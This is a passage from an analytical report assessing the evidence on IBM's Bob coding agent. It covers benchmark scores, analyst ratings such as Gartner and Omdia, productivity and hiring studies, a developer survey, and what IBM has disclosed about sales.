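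### Why a model's benchmark score is not Bob's

Bob appears to have no public benchmark score. A coding benchmark typically gives an agent a real bug report from a software project, then runs tests to see whether the agent fixed the bug.

IBM Research has published scores for a different agent, iSWE-Agent. *IBM’s software engineering agent tops the Multi-SWE-bench leaderboard for Java* reports that two versions of it resolved 33 and 31 percent of the benchmark's Java problems, placing first and second. The result shows that IBM's researchers can build a competitive agent, but it doesn't measure Bob, which has different tools and instructions.

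The models have much higher scores on an easier and better-known benchmark. Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* lists Claude Opus 5 at 97 percent in September 2026. Vals AI ran it inside Mini-SWE-agent, a simple agent that gives different models the same conditions. A customer can't assume that Bob would score 97 percent with the same model, because the software around the model also affects the score. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* reports that models' results rose significantly when the research group improved the agent software, test environments and token limits for its own version of the benchmark in February.

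Bob also uses several models. If its router sent half of the problems to a model that solves 97 percent and the other half to a lighter one that solves 80 percent, Bob would solve 88.5 percent, even if its software were as good as the benchmark's. That figure could rise with better tools or fall if the router chose models poorly.

A good score on SWE-bench Verified would leave most of IBM's claims about Bob untested. The benchmark uses open-source Python projects with tests. It doesn't include RPG programs, undocumented COBOL or 30-year-old calculations that customers must keep exactly as they are.

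### Analyst ratings

Analysts disagree about Bob's place in the market, partly because they compare different things. Gartner published its Magic Quadrant for coding agents, a chart that sorts suppliers into four groups, on 20 May 2026. Virtualization Review's *AI Firms Push Cloud Giants from 'Leaders' Quadrant in Gartner AI Coding* (2026) lists the twelve suppliers Gartner rated. The leaders are Anthropic, Cursor, GitHub and OpenAI, and IBM is not on the list.

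Gartner didn't rate Bob, so Bob's absence is not a negative rating. Bob already had many of the features that Gartner requires, including MCP, human approval and usage reports. It had been on sale for only two months, so it may have missed a deadline or a minimum level of sales. Neither IBM nor Gartner seems to have publicly explained the absence.

Omdia, another research company, rated Bob a leader among tools that work in a code editor. IBM promotes the rating through Azoff (2026), *Enterprise-Scale Software Development in the AI-Native Era with IBM Bob*, an Omdia white paper that IBM commissioned. Azoff writes that Bob's security checks ensure clean code, but reports no test of this claim. The rating was published separately, and nothing in the white paper suggests that IBM paid for the rating.

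Omdia compared 19 suppliers and scored them on criteria such as features, strategy and how much of the development process their products cover, according to GitLab (2026), which Omdia also named a leader. A buyer can learn from this that Bob does many kinds of work, but not how often it does the work correctly.

Two other assessments predate the finished product. Everest Group reviewed Project Bob in *AI-assisted Software Development*. It liked Bob's range but found its roadmap, pricing and connections to other tools unclear, though IBM has since published prices. The public summary doesn't state the review's method or who funded it. IDC named IBM a leader in July 2025, using what IBM describes as a mix of qualitative and quantitative criteria, but that rating was for watsonx Code Assistant rather than Bob.

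### What controlled studies of other tools found

None of the controlled studies tested Bob, but they give some idea of how AI tools affect programmers in general. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, ran the 2025 trial in which AI slowed experienced developers by 19 percent. Its follow-up, published in February 2026, used newer tools. Developers from the first trial took about 18 percent less time with AI, and newly recruited ones about 4 percent less. Both estimates were uncertain enough that AI may have had no effect.

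METR thought its new figures probably understated the benefit. Many developers no longer wanted to do some tasks without AI, so they left those tasks out of the trial. The models have also improved a lot since then. METR's developers worked on projects they knew well. An agent may save more time on code that nobody remembers, which is what many of IBM's customers need help with.

The newest large study, *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* (Raymond and Dillon, 2026), measures hiring instead of speed. It followed 5,414 companies that used GitHub to store their code. These companies review their GitHub contracts on schedules set before Copilot existed, and those with early reviews were more likely to adopt Copilot early. Because the review dates had nothing to do with hiring plans, the study could fairly compare companies with early and late reviews.

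A year after the review, companies were 20 percentage points more likely to have adopted Copilot than those still waiting, and their technical hiring was 7.6 percent lower. Most companies would have made the same decision without the review, so Raymond and Dillon scaled up the hiring difference to estimate Copilot's effect at companies whose decisions the review changed. They estimate that Copilot reduced technical hiring at those companies by 29 percent, from about 55 people a quarter to 39. Hiring of junior software engineers fell by roughly 40 percent, while hiring of experienced engineers held steady. The companies did not dismiss more people. Dillon works for Microsoft, which owns GitHub.

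Lower hiring is consistent with Copilot saving work, but managers may also have hired less because they expected savings that hadn't yet happened. The study can't show how much faster anybody worked. Its data end in June 2025, when Copilot mainly completed lines of code and answered questions. The study is relevant to Bob in one respect, because IBM sells to the same kind of large company. It doesn't support specific figures such as the 45 percent that IBM's staff reported or the 40 percent cut in computing costs that IBM advertises.

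Gartner's forecast is more cautious than IBM's figure. Virtualization Review reports that Gartner expects agents working in the background to make development teams 30 to 50 percent more productive by 2028. IBM's figure would put its staff near the top of that range two years early.

### What developers in large companies want

IBM's researchers asked developers about AI coding tools in May 2025, a month before Bob's internal launch. *Usage, Effects and Requirements for AI Coding Assistants in the Enterprise* reports answers from 57 people at one technology company, working in finance and research as well as software. Of these, 88 percent felt more productive with AI, and 44 people put the gain at 25 percent or more. Many kept only a quarter to a half of the code the AI wrote.

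The people who gained little gave reasons that would apply to any AI coding tool. They said the AI managed routine code but not complicated logic, left out important features, or needed such a detailed request that writing the code by hand was no harder. Some found that it made bugs harder to fix.

Respondents valued correctness above everything else. They also wanted a tool that:

- understands the whole repository and its documentation
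- works with Git and automated builds
- supports less common languages
- adapts to their own coding style
- lets them choose the model
- admits when it is unsure, instead of being "confidently incorrect"

Bob addresses the first four with its code searches, Bob Shell, platform packages, and rules and skills. Users of IBM's online service still can't choose the model. Bob gives confidence scores for the entries in its mainframe data dictionary, but these don't warn users about possible errors in its other answers.

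The survey is good evidence that IBM's researchers knew what enterprise developers wanted. It can't show whether Bob provides what they wanted well enough, because it had only 57 volunteers and didn't measure any work.

### Customers and revenue

IBM has said far more about how many of its own staff use Bob than about how many customers pay for it. In its April and June press releases, IBM gave the number of employees using Bob but no customer count or revenue, and it gave investors no user count in its second-quarter remarks. The closest figure to an outside count is still the 200 public sign-ups from the first weeks of sales.

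Gartner estimated in April that large companies were spending $9.8 billion to $11 billion a year on AI coding tools. A 1% share would bring IBM about $100 million a year. What IBM has published about Bob's sales doesn't show whether they are near that level.
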